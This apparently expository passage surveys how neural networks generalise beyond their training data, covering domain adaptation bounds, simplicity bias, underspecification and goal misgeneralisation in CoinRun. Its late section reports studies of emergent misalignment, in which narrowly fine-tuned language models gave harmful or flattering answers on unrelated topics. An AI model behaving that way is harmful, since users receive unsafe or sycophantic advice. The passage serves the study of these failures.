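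Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate D, because checking whether two hypotheses disagree doesn't require the right answer. Estimating J requires labels from the new domain, because J includes the error of h* there. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough new labels to estimate J accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from the old domain.

They illustrated the theory with linear classifiers that labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The new domain was clothing, and the old ones included books, DVDs and kitchenware. They assumed that J was negligible, because a classifier that counts positive and negative words should work for any product. They approximated the distance between two domains by training another classifier to tell their reviews apart. Classifiers trained on more distant domains made more mistakes on clothing. But for books and DVDs the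 distance alone was well above 1/2, so the bound was useful for ranking the domains but not for predicting the error.

For a large network, D is usually at its maximum, which makes the bound uninformative. If the two domains don't overlap, a flexible enough network can compute two functions that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one. D is then 1, and the bound exceeds 100% however well the network performed in the old domain.

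### Why a small shift can still be fatal

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that no algorithm can do without J if it has no labels from the new domain, even when the two domains look alike and each input keeps its label.

A version of one of their examples uses the whole numbers from 0 to 1,999. The old domain consists of the odd numbers, all labelled "no", and the new domain consists of the even numbers, all labelled "yes". Each hypothesis is a threshold that labels every number below it "yes" and the rest "no". Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so D is only 0.001. A threshold can fit either domain perfectly, but one that fits the odd numbers must label every number from 1 upwards "no", which is wrong for at least 999 of the 1,000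 even numbers. J is therefore 0.999, but it can't be determined from the old labels and the new inputs.

Every number in this example keeps its label when the domain changes. Researchers call this assumption covariate shift, and much work on changing distributions relies on it. When the domains share no inputs, the assumption is consistent with any labels for the new inputs.

A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. The same paper shows that this can fail too. It describes pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly reduces the error in one and greatly increases it in the other.

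### Treating domains as a sample

Another approach is to train on several domains and assume that the next one is of the same general kind. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, treat the domains as independent draws from a distribution over domains. If each domain is a hospital, hospitals are sampled the way individual patients are in the PAC model, and the average error on new hospitals has a similar bound.

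The number of domains now limits the guarantee. One term in the bound is

3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of training domains. With δ = 0.01, this is 2.2 for five hospitals, and it takes about 2,400 hospitals to bring it down to 0.1. Collecting more patients from the same five hospitals doesn't reduce it. The bound also concerns an average, and an average error of 1% is compatible with an error of 20% in one hospital out of twenty.

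Li and colleagues recommend choosing a model's settings by testing it on whole domains that it wasn't trained on. Testing on hospitals left out of training gives better evidence about a new hospital than testing on held-out patients from the training hospitals. But that evidence still depends on the new hospital coming from the same distribution of hospitals, which testing on the existing ones can't confirm.

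### What λ leaves undetermined

Watanabe's theorems are about loss on the distribution that the training examples came from. All parameters that minimise this loss count as optimal, even if their predictions differ from one another on inputs outside that distribution.

Suppose a model predicts a machine's temperature as a·x₁ + b·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two sensors. The true temperature is x₁ plus random noise. During training the two readings are always equal, so only the sum a + b affects the predictions, and every pair with a + b = 1 is optimal. The excess loss is proportional to (a + b − 1)², so λ is 1/2. With a million examples, the expected excess loss λ/n is 0.0000005 nats.

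Then the second sensor fails and reads zero. The prediction becomes a·x₁, but the data have determined only a + b. If a and b each have a standard normal prior, the posterior for a settles around 1/2 with standard deviation 0.71. The Bayesian learner therefore predicts half the true temperature, and more data from when both sensors worked will never correct it.

If the readings had sometimes differed during training, λ would have been 1 and the learner would have needed twice as many examples to reach the same loss, but those examples would have determined both a and b. In this model, the same freedom in a and b makes learning fast inside the validated domain and leaves the predictions outside it undetermined.

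Some of this freedom is harmless. In the network abx with a true slope of 6, every optimal pair (a, b) satisfies ab = 6, so all of them compute the same function on every input. λ is also 1/2 here, so we can't tell from its value whether the optimal parameters agree everywhere or only on the training distribution.

If the density ratio is at most w and the model contains the true rule, the excess loss on the new distribution is at most w times the excess loss on the old one, or about wλ/n. In *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*, Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues derive an upper bound in a very general setting. They find that lower-order terms, normally negligible in large samples, become important when the distribution changes. A learning coefficient measured on the old distribution is therefore not enough to predict the error on the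 new one.

### The case for looking inside the network

In *You Are What You Eat*, singular learning theory researchers Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) accept that networks with the same training loss can behave differently on other inputs. They argue that these differences come from the networks' internal structure, meaning the algorithms and representations they have learned. Someone who understood that structure could predict what a network will do on new inputs, which isn't possible from test scores alone.

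This is true of the two-sensor model, where anyone who reads off a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 knows that the prediction will drop by 10% when the second sensor fails. A large network's parameters can't be read this way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote Watanabe's warning that inspecting the parameters of a singular model doesn't show whether the model has learned what its designer intended. They want to identify higher-level structures, such as circuits, and find out how patterns in the training data produce them.

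Unlike λ/n, Watanabe's free energy formula predicts a preference between solutions that have equal training loss but differ on other inputs. Wang and Murfet relied on this preference in their experiment with brackets.

The formula also suggests that the posterior can favour a shortcut over the intended solution even when the training data distinguish the two. Suppose a shortcut fails only in rare cases, so that its average loss is higher by 0.001 nats per example, but its coefficient is lower by 100. The posterior then gives the shortcut more weight until n/log n reaches 100,000, at about 1.4 million examples. If the rare cases become common after deployment, the shortcut's average loss rises. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect many rare cases and many shortcuts in training AI systems to follow human values.

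Their argument applies to SGD only if training resembles the way a posterior changes as the number of examples grows. As evidence, they cite a 2025 study in which Liam Carroll and co-authors trained transformers on regression problems. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to one with a higher coefficient that memorised the training problems. This is the order the argument predicts, though the study covers only one kind of task.

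The paper also considers the objection that understanding networks this well may be impossible. It replies that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models, but concedes that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach and that there is still no mathematical account of the link between internal structure and generalisation. For now, its position is a research programme and offers no guarantee for a particular network on a particular new input.

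### Odds that validation cannot change

The prior over functions does assign probabilities to what happens outside the validated domain. Suppose f and g agree on every input in that domain and differ elsewhere. For any training set S from the domain that both functions fit, their odds are the same as under the prior:

P_B(f|S)/P_B(g|S) = P(f)/P(g).

More data from the domain can eliminate other functions, but no amount of it changes the odds between f and g. A single labelled input on which f and g differ eliminates one of them.

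If the prior falls like 2^(−K) and g's description is 10 bits longer than f's, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of f. Odds this steep seem to justify trusting the simpler rule on new inputs.

But f can have many alternatives besides g. Ten extra bits can specify up to 1,024 different functions, and if all of them agree with f inside the domain, their combined probability equals that of f. The same is true of the functions that are 20 bits longer, of which there can be about a million. Mingard and colleagues found this balance between the number of functions and the probability of each in networks with a strong simplicity bias.

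The comparison should include only rivals that match f throughout the validated domain, and matching f there uses up some of their extra bits. Suppose a rival needs 4 bits to specify where the domain ends and can use the rest to specify what happens beyond it. Then only 64 rivals are 10 bits longer than f, and their combined probability is 1/16 of f's. Each other length above 4 extra bits adds the same amount, so rivals of 16 different lengths are together as probable as f. If the network can describe the boundary only with a long formula, the rivals are much less probable. The odds therefore depend on how easily the network can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

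Even if a network is overwhelmingly likely to compute a particular function, that function is likely to be correct only if the true rule is simple by the network's own measure. Suppose engineers train a network on a spring stretched by up to 10 centimetres, where the force is proportional to the extension. A network biased towards straight lines will continue the line to 30 centimetres, but a real spring may be permanently deformed by then. A rule can also have a short description in ordinary language without being simple by the network's measure. If the true rule is parity, standard networks would tend to learn some other rule that fits the same data.

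### What the Mingard experiments measure

Mingard and colleagues compared only labellings of up to 100 familiar images, and they describe these labellings as a coarse-graining of the functions on all possible images. Each labelling represents a family of functions that agree on those images but may differ on others. When a labelling has a high probability, the experiment shows that its family is probable, but not how the probability is divided among the functions in it.

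The seven-bit experiments define functions on all 128 possible input strings. But the training strings were drawn from the same 128 strings as the test strings, so no kind of string was systematically missing from training.

Their method would also work with test inputs from a different distribution, since the definition of a function allows any test set. The results on familiar images can't replace that experiment. The tenfold difference between SGD and random sampling there was tiny compared with the gap between good and bad labellings, but two simple rules that both fit the validated domain may differ by only a few bits. If the prior favours one of them by 8 to 1, a factor of ten is enough to reverse the order, and the choice of optimiser could then determine which rule the network applies to new inputs.

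### A limit on mistakes in any order

One guarantee holds under any change of distribution, provided the learner keeps learning. Each function has a prior weight P(f), the weights add up to at most 1, and one of the functions is assumed to be always right. For each new input, the learner predicts by a form of weighted majority, choosing "yes" or "no" according to which answer has more total weight among the remaining functions. It then sees the correct label and discards every function that got it wrong.

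Whenever the learner makes a mistake, it discards all the functions that agreed with its prediction. These hold at least half of the remaining weight, so after M mistakes the remaining weight is at most 2^(−M). The true function gets every label right, so its weight always remains. If that weight is 2^(−30), then 2^(−30) ≤ 2^(−M), so the learner makes at most 30 mistakes.

The proof doesn't assume that the inputs are independent or that they come from any distribution. An adversary could choose them one at a time, and the learner would still make at most 30 mistakes, even over a billion inputs.

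However, all 30 mistakes may come immediately after a shift. Suppose that all functions with nonzero weight agree on the validated inputs, so even a million correct predictions there would rule none of them out. The true function has weight 2^(−30) and answers "yes" to every new input. For each i from 0 to 29, a rival with weight 2^(−(i+1)) answers "yes" to the first i new inputs and "no" to the rest. The weights sum to 1. On the first new input, the rival with weight 1/2 answers "no" and all the other functions answer "yes", so the vote is tied. If the learner resolves ties as "no", it is wrong and discards that rival. The next vote is tied in the same way, and the learner is wrong on each of the first 30 new inputs.

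Earlier data help only if they eliminate rivals. Once the learner has seen a data set S, the remaining weight is P(S), so the number of later mistakes is at most

log₂(P(S)/P(f)) = log₂(1/P_B(f|S)),

where f is the true function. If the true function has a posterior probability of 1/1,000, at most nine mistakes can follow. Validation examples on which all the surviving functions agree don't change this number.

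A network whose parameters are frozen after training lacks this protection, because it computes a single function and keeps it even when it is wrong. If that function mislabels a new kind of input, the network will keep making the same mistake on such inputs. Retraining can restore some of the protection, but only if someone notices the mistakes and supplies the correct labels. Even then, SGD only approximates the posterior, and nobody can compute the exact vote over all the functions of a large network. The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, not their severity, which matters if the first mistake after a shift could be a serious accident.

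## Which rule do networks carry over when several fit the data?

Researchers can test how a network extrapolates by training it on data that fit two rules, then testing it on inputs where the rules differ. Networks often follow the simpler rule, but "simpler" means different things in different experiments, and in several of them researchers offered simplicity only as an explanation after seeing the result. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also learn different rules.

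### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces that the boundary between the classes needs. They designed data in which each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to determine the label. For one feature, a single threshold separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

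Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples breaks its link with the label, so a drop in accuracy shows that a trained network used that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. When the simple feature was missing, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

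A version with images gave the same outcome. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Here, though, the claim that digits are simpler than photographs is a judgement and isn't based on counting the pieces of a boundary.

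The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another data set, it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict them all. The networks still ignored the complex features and got about 95% of the test examples right. They fitted 98% to 100% of the training examples, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule. With enough examples, a list of exceptions takes more bits to describe than a rule with six thresholds. A prior based on description length would then favour the complex rule, so it doesn't fully explain this result.

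Networks don't always ignore complex features. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features kept their predictive power when the simple features identified only some subgroups of the training examples. It compares the networks of Shah and colleagues to a decision tree with one split, and its own networks to a tree with several levels.

### Predicting when the rule will change

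In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used a measure of complexity to predict which rule a network would learn from a given amount of data. Their networks classified handwritten digits as below or above five. The digit's colour also indicated the answer, less reliably than its shape, but was easier to learn.

One explanation treats the network as if it were compressing the training labels. Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, and each label takes extra bits if the rule predicts it badly. Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 2,100, but the colour rule needs half a bit more per example to encode the labels. The shape rule then gives the shorter total when there are more than 4,000 examples.

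To measure a rule's description length, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the rule, so a rule counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then calculated how many examples networks trained on the full data should need before switching features, and repeated this for different levels of noise and complexity. The predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

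The complexity measure predicted the outcome here quantitatively. But it came from training networks on each feature separately, so it doesn't explain why colour is easier for networks to learn than shape. The method also assumes that the candidate rules don't share any features.

More data sometimes led to a worse rule. In a second set-up, each image carried a small watermark that allowed more accurate predictions than the digit's shape, but only for images from the training environments. Using the watermark required memorising a bank of arbitrary patterns. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate number of examples and switched to the watermark when trained on more. As the theory predicts, the switch took more examples when the bank of patterns was larger.

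Marty and colleagues made these predictions from a measure of complexity. Teney, Jiang and colleagues found that tabular data suit a weaker simplicity bias, but only by searching for the most accurate units, so their result doesn't test such a measure.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

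A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In other cases, a shortcut improves accuracy on that distribution. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, so the most accurate classifier for such photographs would use the ink. When training is underspecified, several rules are equally accurate on the training distribution, so which one the network learns can depend on the random seed.

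The same problem affected ten medical networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random starting weights for their final stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

The networks in such a group have the same architecture and training data, so they have the same Bayesian posterior. A simplicity prior might predict how often each rule appears in the group, but it can't identify which rule a particular network has learned. D'Amour and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of the competing rules.

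### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, in which it avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but it appears to pursue the wrong goal.

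An agent can collect many coins without aiming for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent in the game *CoinRun* reached the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, while a program that just moved right and sometimes jumped reached it in 55.5%.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the reward's position worked less well in a maze game where the agent had learned to go to the top right corner, which had always held the reward. The reward had to appear over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

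In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. They suggest that agents tend to learn goals that use simpler features or that bring rewards more often. But they didn't measure the complexity of any of these goals, so the experiments don't test whether simplicity explains the agent's preference.

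### Competing rules in transformers

The statement "The cat does chase the birds that do sing" becomes the question "Does the cat chase the birds that do sing?" This example fits two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main verb's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The cat that doesn't sleep does purr", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't the cat that sleep does purr?"

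Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers on five tasks of this kind, using only examples that fit both rules. Nearly all the networks learned the familiar sentence types almost perfectly. But only those trained to predict every word of both the original sentence and its transformed version applied the hierarchical rule (which follows sentence structure) consistently across all five tasks. On English questions, these networks averaged about 76% on the new sentence types, and results varied between random seeds. Networks trained to predict only the answer often failed to learn the hierarchical rule, so the training objective affected which rule the networks learned.

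A single network could contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that got 30% of the new sentences right and switched off some of its attention heads. Depending on which heads they switched off, the network got either 100% or 0% of the new sentences right, and it still handled the familiar sentences in both cases. After they supplemented the original 100,000 training examples with 10,000 that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the other rule.

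To explain why the networks followed the hierarchical rule, they wrote grammars for a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject. In the linear grammar, the verb agrees with the nearest preceding noun. They gave each grammar a prior probability that falls as the grammar uses more symbols and rules, a method Perfors and co-authors developed in 2011. The table shows the natural logarithm of the product of this prior and the probability the grammar gives to the data. The highest value in each column marks the grammar that best balances simplicity and fit.

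| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word order | −2,355 | −172 |

Transformers trained on the 120 types followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. Those trained on the 12 types showed no preference between the two rules. Ahuja and colleagues consider this consistent with the table, because neither rule has the best score for the 12 types.

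However, the scores count each sentence type once, while the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences. The linear grammar fits the 120 types slightly better, by 23 nats. Over 50,000 sentences that advantage would grow to about 9,600 nats, far more than the 252 nats by which the hierarchical grammar is simpler, so the linear grammar would score better overall. The complexity measure therefore gives the right answer only if it counts each sentence type once.

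Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that the architecture can change which rule a network learns, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers on the bracket task that Wang and Murfet later used, where counting brackets and checking their nesting both fit the training data. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but nesting more common in those with two. If weight decay favours simpler rules, which rule is simpler depends on the network's depth.

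Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay instead answered yes to any new string that began with an opening bracket. This rule would mislabel half of the negative training strings, so the networks must have used a different rule on the training strings. Some training runs produced this combination even though it should be less likely under the odds argument, since describing where one rule gives way to the other takes extra bits. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had passed through a similar stage. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that remnants of the early rule survived and affected only unfamiliar strings.

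A network's attention on familiar strings often predicted which rule it would follow on new ones. Networks with attention heads that tracked misplaced brackets were more likely to check nesting. But in networks with one type of these heads, forcing attention to spread evenly made them follow the nesting rule more closely. The heads therefore interfered with the rule, even though their presence helped predict it.

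### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a smaller data set) to write insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave harmfully". One could argue that the broad rule is simpler, because the narrow rule needs an extra condition to say where it applies. But we can't use this argument to predict how far the behaviour will spread.

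According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and co-authors compared the two solutions and found that, by measures of efficiency and stability, the general one was easier to reach. They made the comparison after emergent misalignment was discovered, so their result helps explain the effect but wasn't a prediction of it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution by trying different learning-rate schedules when fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. None produced a meaningfully better-behaved model at the same or lower training loss. Across most combinations of model and data, harmful behaviour increased as training loss fell. The search varied only the learning-rate schedule, on one model and data set, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

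Some of the effect may not come from learning a harmful rule. In the same study, models fine-tuned on the highest-rated answers to chemistry questions from a public forum also showed some misalignment, though less than models fine-tuned on the lowest-rated answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note that fine-tuning can erase earlier safety training, which makes it hard to separate forgetting from generalisation.

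*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes another explanation, in which language models learn to imitate many characters from their training text and later training selects a helpful assistant. Insecure code suits a malicious character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it moves the model towards that character. The paper also considers whether fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, which could happen at the same time.

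In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far such behaviour spreads in five language models. They fine-tuned the models on unsafe or overly flattering advice in one subject and tested them on others. They converted the percentage of such answers in each test to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. After this conversion, the results for different models and training settings lay close to a single straight line for each pair of subjects.

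When they predicted each model's results from the other four, the line typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. One exception was unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, where one model had a slope of 0.16 and the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The line is an observed pattern that doesn't come from a theory of simplicity, and a developer has to measure it for each pair of subjects.

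Mukherjee and colleagues found that weight decay and limits on the complexity of the parameter update hardly changed the slope for unsafe advice. In the model they examined most closely, slopes differed by at most 0.13 across the settings. This is evidence that penalising large or complex updates does not keep the behaviour narrow, at least over the range they tested.

Restricting which layers could change had a larger effect. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did. If unsafe medical answers rise from 50% to 84%, the first slope implies that unsafe do-it-yourself answers rise from 10% to 26%, and the second that they rise from 10% to 18%. The choice of layers made almost no difference to flattery, which rose at about the same rate in other subjects as in the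 training subject.

The size of these effects also depends on details of the data and the measurement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, largely because the two sets of answers differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that different judges can give the same answers quite different scores, and describes the reason for the broad spread as still contested.

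### Disagreement as a warning

If two networks fit the validated data equally well but give different answers to a new input, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement shows, even without the correct label, that the validated data alone did not determine the answer. D'Amour and colleagues measured how often pairs of their classifiers disagreed on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings. Their classifiers included BiT, a larger model trained on much more data.

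| Classifier and images | Average accuracy (%) | Pairs that disagree (%) | Pairs that agree on a wrong label, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9 | 16.0 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9 | 50.9 | 23.2 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0 | 25.3 | 22.7 |

Disagreement rose sharply on the unfamiliar images, so it does work as a warning. The last column follows from the other two, because two networks can't agree on the right label more often than each of them is right. On ObjectNet, two ResNet-50 networks agree on 49.1% of the images, but both can be right on at most 25.9%. So at least 47% of the labels they agree on are wrong, compared with at least 10% on ImageNet. An engineer who used ImageNet to decide how far to trust agreement could trust it far too much on the new images.

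Independently trained networks can give the same wrong answer because they share the same bias. If the prior favours one rule over another by 1,024 to 1, and training follows the posterior, the chance that at least one of ten networks learns the less likely rule is about 1%. Shah and colleagues found that combining independently trained networks didn't help with their data, because every network ignored the complex features. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level whatever the random seed, so comparing several agents would have done little to reveal the problem.

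One remedy is to train several models that fit the same data in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues describe earlier methods that penalise models for relying on the same features, or for making similar predictions on unlabelled new data. Their own method, a proprietary algorithm called ACE, explored 50 CoinRun levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any rewards. It produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. After a person chose between them, further training on the chosen goal raised the success rate from 59.1% to 71.7%. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, without human help, reached the coin in 65.4% of levels.

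The test covered one game with two obvious candidate goals, and the better agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. A person can choose the right goal only if the method has produced it. Other researchers use formal verification to measure agreement between networks across a whole region of inputs. This can expose disagreements that a sample would miss, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.
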